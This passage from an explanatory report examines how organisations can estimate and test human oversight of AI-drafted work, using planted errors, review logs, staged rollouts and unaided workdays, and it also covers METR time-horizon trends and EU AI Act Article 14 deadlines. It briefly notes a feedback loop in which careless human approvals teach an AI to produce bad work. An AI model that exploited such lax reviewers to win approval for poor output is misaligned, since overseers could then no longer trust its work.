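The AI's error rate may change faster than anything about the staff. METR measures an AI's *time horizon*, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the AI completes on its own with a 50% success rate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated for METR that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). At that rate, it triples in six months and grows tenfold in a year.

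Suppose an AI completes half of the tasks that take a person a day and 80% of tasks one fifth as long, with its success rate falling along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. If its successors improve at METR's rate, they would complete about 73% of the day-long tasks after six months and 88% after a year. A simulation that used the original 50% would by then greatly underestimate the AI's success rate. This is also a problem for studies of deskilling, because a study long enough to measure a year's loss of skill would end with a very different AI from the one it started with.

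METR's figure describes mostly software tasks, 228 of them in the public data that *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* analyses. METR's original data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but METR (2026) noted in January that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3.

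AI may also perform much worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that AI could complete, as extrapolated from benchmarks, with OpenAI's and Google's own data on research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The benchmark trend is therefore a good reason to expect change, but a poor basis for estimating the error rate in a particular office.

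An organisation can measure that error rate by keeping a few hundred past tasks with known answers and running every new model version on them before release. The result can change which policy is cheapest. At the complaints office's prices, and with the same share of mistakes in the risky letters, sending every draft unread becomes the cheapest option once the AI makes fewer than about 1.5 serious mistakes per 100 drafts. The office would need to be sure that the remaining mistakes still cost about €200 each, since one rare, very expensive mistake could outweigh years of savings.

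Reviewers can also change how the AI behaves. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which developers train an AI on human feedback, so careless approvals reinforce bad work.

### Employees who do not consent

Employees who agree to be modelled may differ from those who refuse. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* warns that willingness to take part may be correlated with openness to new experiences, trust in management or job security. A policy designed around the volunteers could then fail for other employees.

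Suppose 30 of 50 reviewers consent to being studied and miss 20% of bad drafts, while the other 20 miss 35%. The simulation would use 20%, although the true average is 26%. If the office knew nothing about the 20 who refused, it could say only that the average was between 12% and 52%. The simulation could also overestimate the average if the most careful reviewers refused because they distrusted the project.

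Simulating more volunteers would not help, because they would have the same bias. The office could compare the two groups using anonymous team totals, if staff agree to that, or rerun the simulation with less favourable values for the people it could not model. It can also make consent easier to give. Vaid and Whillans recommend building the system so that its output cannot be used in performance reviews, and asking for consent again before using the data for a substantially new question. They treat tests on replicas of real employees as closer to an experiment on those employees than to ordinary modelling.

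A pilot that accepts only volunteers has the same problem as the simulation.

### Measurements that can replace assumptions

Four kinds of measurement would replace most of the invented numbers in an oversight simulation:

| Measurement | Assumption it replaces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review logs | Workload, waiting times, how often people reject or change the AI's work | Mistakes that nobody noticed |
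| Known errors planted in the queue | The catch rate and how it changes during the day | Kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant |
| Regular work without AI | The rate of skill loss | Whether people lost ability or changed their habits |
| Staged rollout in random order | The effect of changing the policy | Effects that take longer than the rollout |

The logs should record when a reviewer opened each draft, what they decided, what they changed, how many drafts they had already checked that day, and which version of the AI wrote the draft. Without the version, the office may think a reviewer has become more lenient when in fact the AI has improved.

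Planting mistakes is much faster than waiting for natural ones. In the fatigue model for the complaints office, reviewers catch an average of 86% of the mistakes in the first five drafts of the day and 56% in the last five. If catches are independent, planting 32 mistakes in each of those two groups of drafts would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With five reviewers each getting one planted mistake a day, the test would take 13 working days.

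The planted mistakes should resemble the AI's real ones, including polite letters that promise something the company can't deliver. The office should tell staff that it plants mistakes, without saying where. One planted mistake a day means a reviewer sees 50% more mistakes, so planting fewer over a longer period would be less likely to affect their alertness.

The office should measure unaided work before it starts using the AI. After that, each employee could write replies unaided on one randomly chosen day a month. Mitchell and colleagues connect the need for such practice to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. The unaided days measure skill and may also help preserve it.

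In Wang's simulation, evidence about the reviewers often cost more to gather than it saved through better decisions, so a small office should start by measuring the one or two numbers most likely to change its policy.

### What a randomised trial can establish

In a staged rollout, every team eventually gets the new policy, but the office chooses the starting order at random. Suppose one of six teams starts each month. In the third month, the office can compare the three teams that have started with the three that have not. A busy season or a new AI model affects both groups, so it is less likely to distort this comparison than one between this year and last year. With only six teams, one unusual team can still have a large effect on the result, and staff on teams that are still waiting may pick up the new habits early from colleagues.

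*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani and colleagues, 2026) was a randomised field experiment on how AI affects performance, the combination of different kinds of expertise, and social engagement. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the favourable results.

An earlier working paper on the experiment, from 2025, describes how 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product innovation problems. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. People working alone with AI performed as well as pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. People with AI produced more balanced proposals, whatever their background.

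The experiment tested people working with and without AI, both alone and with a colleague, so the researchers could separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the colleague. A trial like this measures how much the AI adds, whereas *HAAS* has to assume a bonus for shared work. Random assignment also rules out the explanation that any gain came from the best staff being the keenest to use AI.

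The result does not apply to every policy. The participants developed ideas with an AI rather than spending months approving its output. A company that used the experiment to justify replacing second reviewers with AI would be applying it to a different job, in which a colleague's main contribution may be noticing what everyone else missed.

A simulation can still narrow the choice of policies before such a trial. Vaid and Whillans expect simulated employees to lower the chance of a failed pilot, not to make pilots unnecessary.

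### A factory reads that L3 is cheapest

In *HAAS*, a batch costs €139 under strong governance (level L3) and €147 without rules. A manufacturer that adopted L3 would need its staff to supervise an AI in quality inspection, predictive maintenance, process programming and process optimisation. The €8 saving is only about a third of the unexplained €23 difference between two sets of *HAAS* runs without rules.

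The manufacturer should first write down who does these four jobs now, because the simulated saving came partly from moving work from the operator to the AI.

The next step is to test inspection itself. The factory could mix 100 marked defective parts with several hundred good ones and have them inspected by an operator alone, by the AI alone, and by the AI with a supervisor. If a method catches 80 of the 100, its true catch rate is probably between about 72% and 88%. Staff must count the marked parts in and out so that none reaches a customer. The factory should also run the test on night shifts, and record how long each supervisor takes and how long the line waits.

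It also needs the cost of an escaped defect, which *HAAS* leaves out of its ranking. If an escaped defect costs €2,000, one extra defect in every 250 batches cancels the saving from L3. An extra 15 minutes of supervision per batch, at €32 an hour, also cancels it.

| Finding | What the manufacturer should do |
|---|---|
| The AI already does the four jobs alone | Ignore the simulated saving and ask whether a supervisor would prevent enough defects to pay for their time |
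| Operators alone catch clearly more defects than the supervised AI | Keep inspection with the operators and consider L3 only for the other jobs |
| The supervisor catches hardly any defects that the AI misses | Have the supervisor inspect some parts before seeing the AI's verdict, and test again |
| The line often waits for approval | Add a second supervisor or reduce the number of approvals, then recalculate the cost |
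| L3 catches at least as many defects and costs less in the test | Introduce it line by line in random order, and keep measuring |

If L3 passes the first tests, the manufacturer should also measure how well operators inspect without the AI, before the rollout and every few months after it. A clear decline would be a reason to schedule regular unaided inspections, even if L3 was still saving money. If the supplier replaces the AI model, the factory should repeat the test with the marked parts.

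### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The law may require human oversight whatever a simulation shows. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. The provider can build them into the system, or the organisation using it can put them in place. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output and override it, and they must be aware that they may rely on it too much. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must verify critical decisions, with some exceptions for law enforcement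 and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it:

| High-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the Annex III fields. An AI that drafts replies about late parcels would normally fall outside them. A live version of *HAAS* might assign tasks to individual employees according to their measured fatigue. Such a program could count as high-risk because the employment category covers some systems that allocate work based on a person's behaviour or traits.

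The amendment removes machinery from the products to which Article 14 applies directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Under the amended rules, an AI intended only for quality control unrelated to safety has no safety function. However, it may still count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people, so the manufacturer should check this before treating its factory inspection system as exempt.

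A simulation alone cannot prove compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Act presumes compliance only for systems that follow harmonised standards, which are technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then. It covers the provider's quality management, and the rest were still in development.

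A company could still include a simulation in its records to explain why it chose a particular policy. But Article 14 concerns whether people can oversee the system effectively. If the modeller set the simulated reviewer to catch 71% of mistakes, the simulation is not evidence that real reviewers would catch that many. It would be much stronger evidence if the company's own overseers, using the real interface, found planted errors and stopped the AI in time. The simulation could help the company choose the conditions for that test, such as the end of a night shift with three lines waiting for approval.
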